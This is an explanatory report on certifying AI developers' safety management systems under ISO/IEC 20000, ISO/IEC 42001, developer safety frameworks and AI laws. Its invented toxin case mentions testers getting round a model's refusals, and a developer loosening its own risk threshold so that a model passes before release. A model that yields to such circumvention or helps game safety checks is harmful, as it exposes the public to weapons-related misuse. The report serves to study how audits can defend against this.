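# Auditing AI Developers' Safety Management Systems on the ISO/IEC 20000 Model: How It Is Done and What a Certificate Shows

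## Management system audits and the ISO/IEC 20000 model

ISO/IEC 20000-1 is an international standard for managing IT services, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets minimum requirements for how a provider plans, delivers and improves its services, and independent auditors certify that a provider meets them within a stated scope. Companies that develop AI systems have comparable policies, responsible staff, procedures and records for identifying, reducing and monitoring the risks of what they build, which together make up a safety management system. The question is whether auditors can certify a safety management system in the same way, and what the certificate would show.

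Auditors can, in broad terms, use the ISO/IEC 20000 model to audit AI developers' safety management systems, provided that someone supplies requirements written for AI safety, because the audit method depends little on the subject managed. The certificate would show that the developer had the required processes and followed them, within the stated scope and as far as the auditors looked. It would not by itself be evidence that the developer's AI systems are safe.

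### Management system standards

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to set objectives and work towards them. A company has part of one if it decides who may approve purchases, writes the rule down and occasionally checks whether people follow it. A management system standard lists what the system must contain for a particular purpose. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 20000-1 covers the service management system a provider uses to run its IT services.

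ISO's committees write management system standards to a common outline, called Annex SL after its place in the drafting rules. The outline sets the order of the clauses, many of the definitions and much of the wording, so that a company can manage quality, security and services in one system. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, follows the same outline. An auditor who knows one of these standards can quickly learn the layout of another, but still needs to know the subject it covers.

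### Audits, certification and accreditation

ISO/IEC 20000-1 (ISO/IEC, 2018) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far an organization fulfils the audit criteria. The audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and conformity is the fulfilment of a requirement. A note to the definition of conformity extends the term to requirements that an organization sets for its own service management system, in addition to those in the standard. If a provider's own rules require a monthly review of open risks but it holds the review only twice a year, it has a conformity problem even if the standard sets no such interval.

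The same text distinguishes audits by who conducts them. In a first-party or internal audit, the organization examines itself, using its own staff or an outsider acting on its behalf. A second-party audit is conducted by someone with an interest in the organization, usually a customer examining a supplier. A third-party audit is conducted by an independent body. For an AI developer, the three auditors could be, for example, its internal audit department, a bank reviewing its procedures before buying access to a model, and a certification body, which audits the management system and issues the certificate.

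Many organizations use the standard without getting certified. Lynda Cooper, the project editor of ISO/IEC 20000-1, recommends this in an article for itSMF UK, an association of service managers. Cooper writes that the requirements can serve as a plan for the essentials and that organizations can check their progress through internal audits. To get certified, Cooper adds, an organization must meet every requirement and undergo an independent assessment by a certification body.

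An accreditation body, usually a national organization such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks the certification bodies. Cooper describes this process in APMG International's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of service management systems*. The accreditation body assesses whether a certification body works to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and whether its auditors are competent and objective. For service management, a 13-page supplement, ISO/IEC 20000-6, adds rules on matters such as auditors' knowledge and the length of an audit. These rules apply to the certification body and add no requirements for the service provider.

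The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies, has run an arrangement under which its members recognize one another's accreditations for listed standards. According to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published* (2021), the arrangement covered ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 20000-1. Some certification schemes have no accreditation at all. APMG International mentioned that it ran one when writing about the figures for 2016. The word "certified" on a provider's website therefore doesn't show whether anyone has checked the certifier.

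### Certifying a system, a product, a service or a person

Several kinds of certificate could apply to a company that offers a language model over the internet. A management system certificate would state that the company has the processes a standard requires, such as those for handling incidents. A product certificate would state that a particular version of the model meets stated requirements, based on tests or other examination. A certificate for the online service would be similar, with requirements for properties such as availability or response time. One of the company's engineers could also hold a certificate of personal competence.

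Bodies that certify products, processes and services follow ISO/IEC 17065, while those that certify persons follow ISO/IEC 17024. The final draft of the new edition of ISO/IEC 17065, which the Estonian standards body EVS lists as *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), counts services as a kind of product. The American National Standards Institute's *Global Trends in the Certification of Persons* explains that a certified individual has demonstrated the competence needed to practise.

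The two terms people most often confuse are "management system" and "service". An ISO/IEC 20000 certificate covers how a provider manages its services, so it is inaccurate to call the services themselves "ISO 20000 certified". Auditors do not measure the services against a required level of quality, because the standard does not set one. It would be the same mistake to describe an AI model as certified when the certificate covers the company's procedures, and the consequences could be more serious than they are for IT services.

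### Origin, editions and use of ISO/IEC 20000-1

The first edition, ISO/IEC (2005), grew out of BS 15000, a British standard for IT service management. According to the marked-up comparison of editions in ISO/IEC (2018), the second edition, published in 2011, introduced the term "service management system" and required providers to apply the Plan-Do-Check-Act improvement cycle to every part of that system. The third edition, published in September 2018, adopted the Annex SL outline and dropped the Plan-Do-Check-Act requirement because many improvement methods work with a management system. Certified providers had three years to adapt. *ISO/IEC 20000-1 Revision Update*, from the British standards body BSI, gives 29 September 2021 as the last day on which certificates to the 2011 edition were valid.

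The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 20000-1 is still in force. According to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC (2018), ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2023, and its only amendment, on climate action, dates from 2024. A revision does not seem imminent. The responsible committee's plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40's *SC 40 Business Plan 2025* (2025), mentions only a "potential revision" of ISO/IEC 20000-1 and lists no revision of either that standard or ISO/IEC 20000-6 among the projects in development. ISO/IEC 20000-6, the supplement for certification bodies, is still in its first edition, ISO/IEC (2017), which ISO confirmed in 2022.

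The related standards for certifiers have changed more. In April 2026, the American accreditation body ANAB announced new editions of the standards for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons (*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available*, 2026). ISO/IEC 17065 has reached its final draft. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which dates from 2015 and matters most for management system audits, was not among the new editions.

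A further part of the series, ISO/IEC 20000-19, is in preparation and has AI in its title. The ISO/IEC abstract describes guidance for providers that use AI within a service management system to deliver and improve their own services. The document contains no requirements for the companies that develop the AI, so it does not link service management to AI safety.

The ISO Survey for 2024 counted 27,332 valid ISO/IEC 20000-1 certificates covering 43,277 sites, according to Global STD's summary, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). That puts the standard eighth among the management system standards in the survey, far behind ISO/IEC 27001, with 96,709 certificates, and ISO 9001, with almost 1.5 million.

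The trend is harder to interpret than the total. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40 reports 3,670 certificates and 6,652 sites for 2023, while ISO had counted 7,846 certificates in 2020. The more than sevenfold increase from 2023 to 2024 is hardly believable as growth. The count for ISO 9001 also jumped between those two surveys, from 837,978 to 1,474,118, and APMG International had warned years earlier that the totals fluctuate with the number of certification bodies that take part. Most of the difference probably comes from which bodies reported. The survey also leaves out certificates from unaccredited schemes. The figures do support calling this kind of audit routine, since thousands of organizations have gone through it, in 92 countries by the committee's count.

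### What clauses 4 to 10 require

The requirements take up about 20 pages. Clauses 1 to 3 cover the standard's scope, references and definitions, and the obligations begin with clause 4.

| Clause | Subject | What the organization has to do, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Work out which circumstances and interested parties matter; define the scope of the service management system |
| 5 | Leadership | Show commitment by top management; set a policy; assign roles and authority |
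| 6 | Planning | Address risks and opportunities; set objectives; plan the service management system |
| 7 | Support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication, documents and knowledge |
| 8 | Operation | Run the service management processes, from the service catalogue to information security |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measure results; conduct internal audits and management reviews; report on services |
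| 10 | Improvement | Correct nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement); keep improving |

An auditor of quality or information security would find much of this familiar. Clause 8 is the part specific to IT services and fills about half of the 20 pages.

The incident management clause shows how detailed the standard's requirements are. The provider must record and classify each incident, prioritize it based on impact and urgency, escalate it if necessary, resolve it and close it. It must also define in advance what counts as a major incident. When one occurs, the provider has to follow a documented procedure, put someone in charge, keep top management informed and review the incident afterwards. An auditor can check all of this against records. The clause sets no limit on the number of incidents or the hours taken to resolve them.

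The provider needs a written change policy that defines which items are under change control, the categories of change (including emergency changes) and how to recognize a change that could seriously affect customers. The provider and the interested parties decide on each request by considering its risks, benefits and feasibility. Before an approved change goes live, staff must verify it, test it where possible, and plan how to reverse or repair it if it fails.

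Supplier management covers the companies the provider depends on. Each external supplier needs a contract that sets out the services, the targets and each side's responsibilities, and someone at the provider must be accountable for the relationship. The provider monitors the supplier's performance at planned intervals. It must also compare the supplier's targets with its own promises to customers, since a provider that guarantees repair within four hours has a risk to manage if its data centre operator guarantees repair within eight.

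Under ISO/IEC 20000, a deployed AI model giving a user usable instructions for a weapon would count as an incident, a new version of the model as a change, and the firms that provide computing power or training data as suppliers. The standard's service clauses fit AI developers only partly, because they deal with interruptions and faults that somebody notices, and some AI risks come from abilities that nobody has looked for yet.

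### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

An organization that claims conformity to ISO/IEC 20000-1 may not exclude any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, whatever its size or line of business. The 2011 edition had the same rule for clauses 4 to 9. A provider that handles incidents very well but does not budget for its services cannot get a certificate for incident handling alone. The provider does choose the scope, meaning the services, units and sites that its service management system covers, but every requirement applies within that scope. Two certificates therefore rest on the same requirements even when they cover very different services.

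The rule still applies when a provider outsources work. Other companies may do work under clauses 6 to 10, such as running the service desk and the incident process, as long as the provider remains accountable and can demonstrate its control over them. The provider itself must answer for clauses 4 and 5. Under the companion guidance, in the Estonian edition by EVS (2023), a consultant may, for example, draft the first service management plan, but another company cannot supply the provider's top management. A provider that hands over all its services, service components or processes cannot conform, because it would have nothing left to manage.

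The standard is much less strict about methods. According to its foreword, the 2018 edition removed detail "to concentrate on what to do", and the organization decides how. For example, providers no longer need a configuration management database, only adequate information about the configuration of their services. They must plan capacity, but need not keep a document called a capacity plan. They also do not have to use the standard's vocabulary or arrange their processes in its order. A writer for Advisera, which sells document templates, reports having seen paper incident records work for a one-person support operation with a single customer, but advises against them. Providers that want more instruction can turn to frameworks such as ITIL, a widely used body of service management guidance that has more pages on a single process than the standard has in total.

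Because providers choose their own methods, the same standard can apply to a two-person firm and a multinational. But the auditor must then judge whether the chosen method meets the requirement, rather than check it against a prescribed one. This is fairly easy for incident records. It would be harder for a requirement to "assess dangerous capabilities", because a superficial method and a thorough one could produce equally neat records.

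The standard sets no requirements for products or tools, such as the ticketing software, servers or programs that a provider uses or delivers, although it can help someone who is developing or buying tools to support a service management system. This exclusion is sensible for IT services because other standards and the customer's own tests cover the products. But an AI developer's product is the AI system, where most of the danger lies. An audit on the ISO/IEC 20000 model that kept the exclusion would examine how the developer manages the AI system without setting any requirements for the system itself.

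### What "minimum requirement" means

The requirements set a minimum for how a provider manages a service, not for how well the service performs. Suppose a small provider runs an archive of old payroll records for a chain of shops. The two agree on availability of 95%, which allows 36 hours of outage in a 30-day month, and on a response to ordinary faults within two working days. Most cloud customers would find these targets poor, but the shops consult the archive perhaps twice a week and prefer the low price. The provider measures and reports availability every month. When it falls to 93% one month, staff trace the outages to a failing disk array and replace it. This provider conforms to the service-level requirements even though it missed a modest target.

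A competitor promises 99.99% availability, or little more than four minutes of outage in the same month, and its service rarely fails. But it does not measure its availability and has not reviewed the figure with the customer since the contract began. Although any user would prefer its service, this provider does not conform.

Both results follow from how the requirements work. ITG's *Service Level Management (SLM)*, in which a provider answers the 2011 edition point by point, reproduces the relevant requirements. For each service, the provider must agree one or more service level agreements with the customer, include targets in them, and review them with the customer at planned intervals. The 2018 edition keeps the core of these requirements, and neither edition gives a figure for the targets. An older description of the series by ISO/IEC (2005) also relies on agreement, referring to the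 best possible service "within agreed resource levels".

The ISO/IEC 20000 model works reasonably well for IT services because customers can judge the service. They know what an outage costs them, notice when a system is down, and can take their business elsewhere. An AI developer that adopted the model unchanged would set its own limit for acceptable risk, measure itself against that limit, and act when it exceeded it. It would conform whether the limit was strict or lax. Many of the people who would bear the consequences of a serious failure are not its customers and have not agreed to the limit.

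## Choosing the requirements to audit an AI developer against

An auditor of IT services takes the process requirements from ISO/IEC 20000-1 and the service levels from the provider's agreement with its customer. AI developers have half a dozen texts to choose from. The main question about each is whether it sets a minimum itself or only requires the developer to set one and follow it.

Certification auditors work with both kinds of requirement. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1. These clauses require the audit criteria to include a management system standard and the processes and documents that the client has developed for its management system. A developer's promise therefore becomes auditable once the developer makes it part of that system.

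An invented case makes the texts easier to compare. Three weeks before a planned release, a developer's testers find that its new language model, unlike the previous one, gives people with basic laboratory training real help in making a known toxin. The model refuses direct requests, but the testers get round the refusals within an afternoon.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

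ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard closest to ISO/IEC 20000-1. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reprints the 2023 international text unchanged. Clauses 4 to 10 follow the common outline. Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one.

At its core, the standard requires the developer to make and document a series of decisions about risk. The developer first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses the possible consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with the criteria. A separate impact assessment covers what an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies, and the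 developer must consider the results in its risk assessment. Next, it chooses treatments and controls and writes a plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The developer repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

None of these steps sets a limit on acceptable risk. A note refers the reader to two other ISO/IEC documents on how much risk an organization is willing to take. The definition of risk is also broader than a safety engineer would expect. It is the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad, and the organization has to identify the risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. A developer can conform whether its criteria rule out help with toxins or treat it as acceptable on the ground that textbooks offer much the same.

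The statement of applicability records which controls the developer considers necessary and why it included or excluded each control. Under Annex A, an organization need not use every listed control and may design its own. It can justify excluding a control if its risk assessment does not show a need for the control and no outside rule requires it. The exclusion may cover the whole organization or a single AI system. Some companies publish the document. SAP's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability*, for example, compares the software company's controls with those in Annex A.

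Many exclusions are harmless. For example, a company that trains its models entirely on its own data has little use for a control on selecting data from elsewhere. Other exclusions could make the audit much less meaningful. A developer might rate the risk of misuse as low and therefore leave out the control on verification and validation, which requires it to define how it tests a system and by what criteria. The auditor can challenge this, because ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for AI management systems, makes it an objective of the audit to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls. But the auditor has to argue from the client's risk assessment, which uses criteria the client wrote.

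ISO/IEC 20000-1 is stricter about exclusions than ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't let an organization exclude incident, change or supplier management, because these are in clause 8, where exclusions aren't allowed. Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 is about a page long and mostly requires the organization to carry out the assessments and treatments it has planned. The controls for testing, deployment, monitoring, event logs and telling users about incidents are in Annex A, and a developer can leave them out if it gives reasons. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can therefore cover different sets of controls.

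The scope section of ISO/IEC 42001 does not forbid excluding clauses, and a note says that an organization's role, for example as developer or user of AI, can affect how far the requirements apply. ISO/IEC 42006 mostly closes this gap through its requirements for certification bodies. According to the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the certification body must confirm that the client addresses all requirements within the scope.

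The deployment control bears most directly on the toxin case. A developer that includes it must document a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Annex B suggests requirements such as passed tests, performance figures and management sign-offs. If a system misses its evaluation criteria, the guidance is that the developer should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, but it does not bar the release.

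ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals but no outside audit. As with ISO/IEC 20000-1, the organization decides whether to seek certification.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

A safety framework addresses findings like the toxin result much more directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in the first category if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which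 decides.

An auditor can do more with this framework than with a bare requirement to have risk criteria, because it names a harm and ties it to a release decision. Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" still leave a lot to the company's judgement, and OpenAI can rewrite the framework. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion among its tracked categories and graded risks on four levels. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and the two lower levels. It also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to satisfy itself that the risk landscape had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

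Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed even more. Version 2.2, effective May 2025, narrowed one of the policy's security standards to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. Days later, Anthropic applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general commitment to hold back a model until adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic replaced it with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

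The change affects what an auditor can check. In January 2026, an auditor using the policy as a criterion could have checked whether a release met a condition for releasing. By March, much of the work would have been checking whether Anthropic had published the reports it promised and whether its records supported them.

Neither framework requires a certification audit, although both companies provide for some outside review. A developer could also leave its published framework out of the management system it submits for certification, so auditors would see only the internal procedures. To prevent this, the audit criteria would have to name the framework, with its version and date.

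### Article 17 of the EU AI Act and EN 18286

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, with written policies, procedures and instructions covering the 13 subjects listed in Article 17. These include a strategy for regulatory compliance, testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. High-risk systems are those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

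The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The standard that supports Article 17 has been adopted before the article's duty applies. Its draft was called prEN 18286, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. The European Commission made it applicable as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. The law presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) makes a strong claim for a standard whose related duty is still a year away, announcing it with the words "This standard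 changes everything".

The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), broke with the older management system standards by defining quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements. It noted that this differs from ISO 9001, where customers' expectations count. It defined risk as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider had to comply with every applicable essential requirement of the Act, on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. It could not use a statement of applicability to exclude human oversight, for example. It could choose its own technical solution, but then had to supply objective evidence that the solution met the requirement.

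So this draft does set a minimum, but mostly in words rather than numbers. It left the provider to set the numerical limits or other measures for accepting a test result. After a change to a system, the risks had to remain acceptable "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system". The draft referred to a companion standard, prEN 18228, for the method of managing risk, and that standard was itself still a draft when it went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

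Article 17 also fits the toxin case poorly. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose language model does not count as one just because it is dangerous. If the developer also sold the model as a tool for sorting job applications, it would need a quality management system for that tool, but that system would cover help with toxins at most as a foreseeable misuse.

Whether Article 17 involves an outside audit depends on the Act's conformity assessment routes, which this report covers later. Providers of systems for most of the uses the Act lists may assess themselves. For AI in regulated products, the European Union now requires that the quality management system be assessed as part of the product's own conformity assessment, which may or may not involve an outside body.

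### The EU code of practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Three other texts deal with the most capable general-purpose models. One is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the underlying duties in the Act are mandatory, and since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to fine developers for breaching them.

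The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatory defines its own risk tiers, justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. It must also give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model.

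Even a fixed list of risks changes what an auditor checks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories three months before the code appeared with manipulation on its list. An auditor using the code would check that OpenAI had assessed manipulation, but one using OpenAI's framework alone would not look for a capability threshold on it.

The code requires independent external evaluators to test the model. A signatory may do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. For the management system as a whole, the code calls for an internal audit function or an equivalent, with external assurance "as appropriate", so an outside audit is not mandatory. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish an assessment of whether such codes are adequate.

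California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and decides on deployment. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

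SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, in part, by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or damage of more than $1 billion in a single incident. The law fixes that definition but lets the developer choose its capability thresholds. In the toxin case, the developer might argue that nobody could harm that many people with this particular toxin, and if that were right, the law's main duties would barely apply to the finding. But a developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 requires no outside audit. A version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before the final vote.

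New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not require an outside audit. The prohibition would have been the only rule in either state's law to set a minimum standard for the decision to release a model.

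A certification auditor could draw criteria from any of these laws, but regulators and courts decide whether the developer has broken them. A note in the NABCB checklist states that a management system certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor examines whether the developer has a working process for meeting its legal duties.

### The toxin case under each text

The table assumes that the developer falls under each text and that the audit criteria include it.

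| Text | What the developer must do before release | What an auditor could record as a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risk and impact again if the new model is a significant change; compare the result with its own criteria; have managers approve the treatment and accept the remaining risk | No new assessment; a risk above the developer's own limit with no approved treatment; a release test that it listed as a control but skipped |
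| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Decide whether the capability is "High"; if so, have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Release of a "High" model without the required safeguards or without the internal review |
| Article 17, read with the 2025 draft of EN 18286 | For the model as such, nothing; for a high-risk system built on it, complete the validation and review any risk not previously accepted | Validation still open on the release date; no documented limits for accepting test results |
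| EU code of practice | Analyse the weapons risk; find it acceptable by its own justified criteria; have external evaluators test the model; report to the AI Office | Release despite a finding of "not acceptable"; no external evaluators and no recorded ground for doing without them |
| SB 53 | Follow its own framework; publish a summary of the risk assessment by the time of release | A step in the framework left out; a summary that omits the finding |
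| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Follow its own published framework, much as in California | A step in the framework left out |

Most entries in the last column describe a developer that forgot, skipped or concealed something. Auditors are good at finding such failures, and the failures matter. For example, a company that never repeats its assessment after a result like this has a serious problem.

A developer that follows every step but raises the threshold is much harder to catch. Suppose its risk committee meets a week after the finding, concludes that the old threshold, "meaningful help to a novice", was too cautious, and changes it to help well beyond what a textbook and a search engine provide. The committee records its reasons, the testers compare the results again and find that the model now falls below the threshold, and the company releases the model on the planned date.

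Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor would find a complete set of records. The strongest basis for a finding is the requirement that repeated risk assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", which is hard to reconcile with a limit that changed after the measurement. But the standard also expects the organization to maintain its criteria, and a certification body would probably hesitate to call a documented revision a nonconformity. In California, the developer would have to justify the change in public, possibly after the release. Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive the revised framework and could dispute the new threshold, and a regulator that knows the subject is better placed to do that than an auditor whose client wrote the criteria.

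### Flexible criteria and cheap conformity

One good reason to let developers set their own limits is that the science moves quickly. OpenAI revised its list of tracked capabilities after 16 months, whereas ISO/IEC took six and then seven years to publish new editions of ISO/IEC 20000-1. If a committee had set a numerical limit for toxin tests in 2023, it would have based the limit on that year's tests and models, and developers might have kept meeting it long after the tests stopped measuring anything useful. A poorly chosen limit can also do harm by drawing effort away from risks that nobody had listed.

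Organizations also vary. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains the largest models, and a limit on help with toxins would be irrelevant to the hospital. The amended Article 17 handles differences in size sensibly. A provider should implement its quality management system in proportion to the size of its organization, but every provider must respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection needed for its systems to comply.

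The objection to self-set criteria is that they make conformity easy. Two developers might both get the toxin result. The first has promised in its framework that outside experts will attack the safeguards for four weeks before any release. It stops after three weeks, having found and fixed several weaknesses, and receives a nonconformity. The second has promised "appropriate testing", so it conforms after testing for two days.

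The second developer's certificate costs less and looks the same. Worse, the first developer learns that being specific was a mistake. When a company's own rules are part of the audit criteria, every precise promise is another way to fail, and breaking one can also bring a penalty under SB 53. A careful lawyer would advise vaguer wording. It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI or Anthropic loosened their frameworks for this reason, since both gave other reasons, including competition and a better understanding of the risks. But wider use of audits would strengthen the incentive to be vague.

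*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors more say. They would evaluate a leading developer against its stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practices, and could define metrics and criteria themselves "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". The paper warns that auditing could otherwise become a checkbox exercise. This approach would deal with the promise of "appropriate testing", because the auditor could decide what is appropriate. But it would lose some of what makes the ISO/IEC 20000 model useful, because two certificates would no longer mean the same thing if each auditor set the criteria. A developer would also have some influence over the criteria through its choice of auditor.

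The disagreement is partly about whether anything in AI safety is settled enough to write into a standard. A defensible numerical limit for dangerous capability probably isn't, but a certification scheme could already set several rules for how a developer decides whether to release a model. It could use clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 as the base and prohibit developers of the most capable models from excluding the controls on impact assessment, testing, deployment, monitoring and incidents. It could make the four risks in the EU code compulsory and add a specified version of the developer's published framework to the criteria. It could also require each release to be judged against the limit in force when testing began, so that a looser limit would apply only to later models.

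ISO/IEC 42006 permits such a scheme, because it allows certification to require documents other than ISO/IEC 42001, and auditors may compare a client's controls with more than those in Annex A. Under these criteria, the developer that moved its threshold a week after the finding would receive a nonconformity, and so would the one that left testing out of its statement of applicability. A developer that set a lax limit from the start would still conform. To change that, someone other than the developer would have to set the limit. As of late 2026, neither the EU nor California nor New York has set one for a capability like this.

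## Setting the scope of the certificate

Strict requirements do little if they apply to the wrong part of a company. A developer could accept every rule on testing and release but limit its certificate to the public chatbot, leaving out the teams that train and test the next model. IT service providers can also choose what their certificates cover, and ISO/IEC 20000-3 gives guidance on making that choice.

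### How a service provider sets its scope

The current edition of that guidance, ISO/IEC (2019), adds no requirements to ISO/IEC 20000-1. It explains who can conform and how to word a scope, and about half of its 28 pages are sample scope statements. ISO/IEC 20000-6, the supplement for certification bodies, recommends using the guidance.

A scope should state clearly which organization and services it covers. The organization can be one department of a large corporation, but a certificate normally goes to a single legal entity, not to a group of unrelated companies. Providers often list their sites as well, and some limit the scope to certain customers. For example, a bank's IT department might certify the services it runs for the branches but not those for the trading floor. It makes no difference whether the customers pay or whether the provider owns the equipment. The guidance also suggests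 stating what is outside the scope where that helps, and showing the scope to current and prospective customers who ask.

Under the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 that NABCB reproduces, the provider proposes a scope in its application and lists its sites and any outsourced processes that affect conformity. After reviewing the application and discussing it with the provider, the certification body decides which sites, units and processes the auditors will examine. One audit may cover only part of the certificate's scope, but all the audits together must match it. O’Reilly's *Implementing Service Quality based on ISO/IEC 20000*, a management guide to the 2011 edition, describes the certification body's validation of the scope as a precondition for certification. The certification body can therefore reject a scope that would mislead readers, but a provider with forty services may still choose to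 certify only one.

Kyndryl, a large IT services company, has published a certificate with a broad and uninformative scope. Bureau Veritas (2024) certified the service management system of the company's "service markets, innovation centers and delivery centers", with the purpose of "supporting the provision of IT services in accordance with the service catalogue". The certificate, which was valid until 16 April 2026, lists 22 locations in six countries, all with the same scope. It doesn't name any services, so a customer would need the service catalogue to find out whether the certificate covered, for example, its backups.

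Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has a much narrower scope in India. According to AWS's *India ISO/IEC 20000-1:2018*, the certificate covers only the data centre operations that support two managed services, a security operations centre and a network operations centre, in the Mumbai and Hyderabad regions. The certification body is EY CertifyPoint. A company that rents servers from AWS in Mumbai can see that the scope doesn't mention server rental.

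### Suppliers and outsourced work

Few providers run everything themselves. ISO/IEC distinguishes external suppliers, such as a data centre operator, from internal suppliers, which are parts of the same company that are outside the scope, as a procurement department often is. A customer can also be a supplier, for example by running the service desk for a service it buys.

The provider needs a documented agreement with each supplier. A customer that is also a supplier should have two agreements, one for what it receives and one for what it supplies. Otherwise, if the customer leaves, its work as a supplier may stop too, and the provider may no longer conform. The provider often has no contract with subcontractors, so the main supplier should manage those that matter to the service.

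Work that other companies do for the provider remains within the scope. The provider has to identify each service, component and process that another party operates, record who that party is, and show how it controls that party. Most of the evidence comes from the provider's own files, such as contracts, performance reports and the minutes of review meetings.

ISO/IEC 20000-1 sets the outer limit on scope by ruling out a provider that hands all its processes over to other companies. The auditor would be assessing those companies instead, and the certificate would name the wrong organization. The limit is generous, since a provider that keeps a few processes and properly controls the rest can still pass.

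A start-up would fail this test if it put its brand on another company's model and paid that company to host the model, handle incidents and approve updates. A developer that trains its own models on rented computers with purchased data would easily pass, but it would have difficulty showing control over suppliers much larger than itself. The advice on customers that are also suppliers fits the AI industry well. Microsoft, for example, provides OpenAI with computing power and builds OpenAI's models into its own products.

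### What an AI developer could include or leave out

The table lists eight activities that a developer could put inside or outside the scope. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Activity | What auditors could examine if it is inside | What they might miss if it is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | How staff and contractors select, filter and document data | Laboratory protocols for toxins in the training data |
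| Training | Who approves a large training run; what staff check while it is under way | Warning signs in an early version of the model |
| Safety evaluation | Test plans, results and the way testers report bad news | A test that the team skipped for lack of time |
| Release decisions | The risk limit in force, the evidence and the signed decision | A release that managers approved over the testers' objections |
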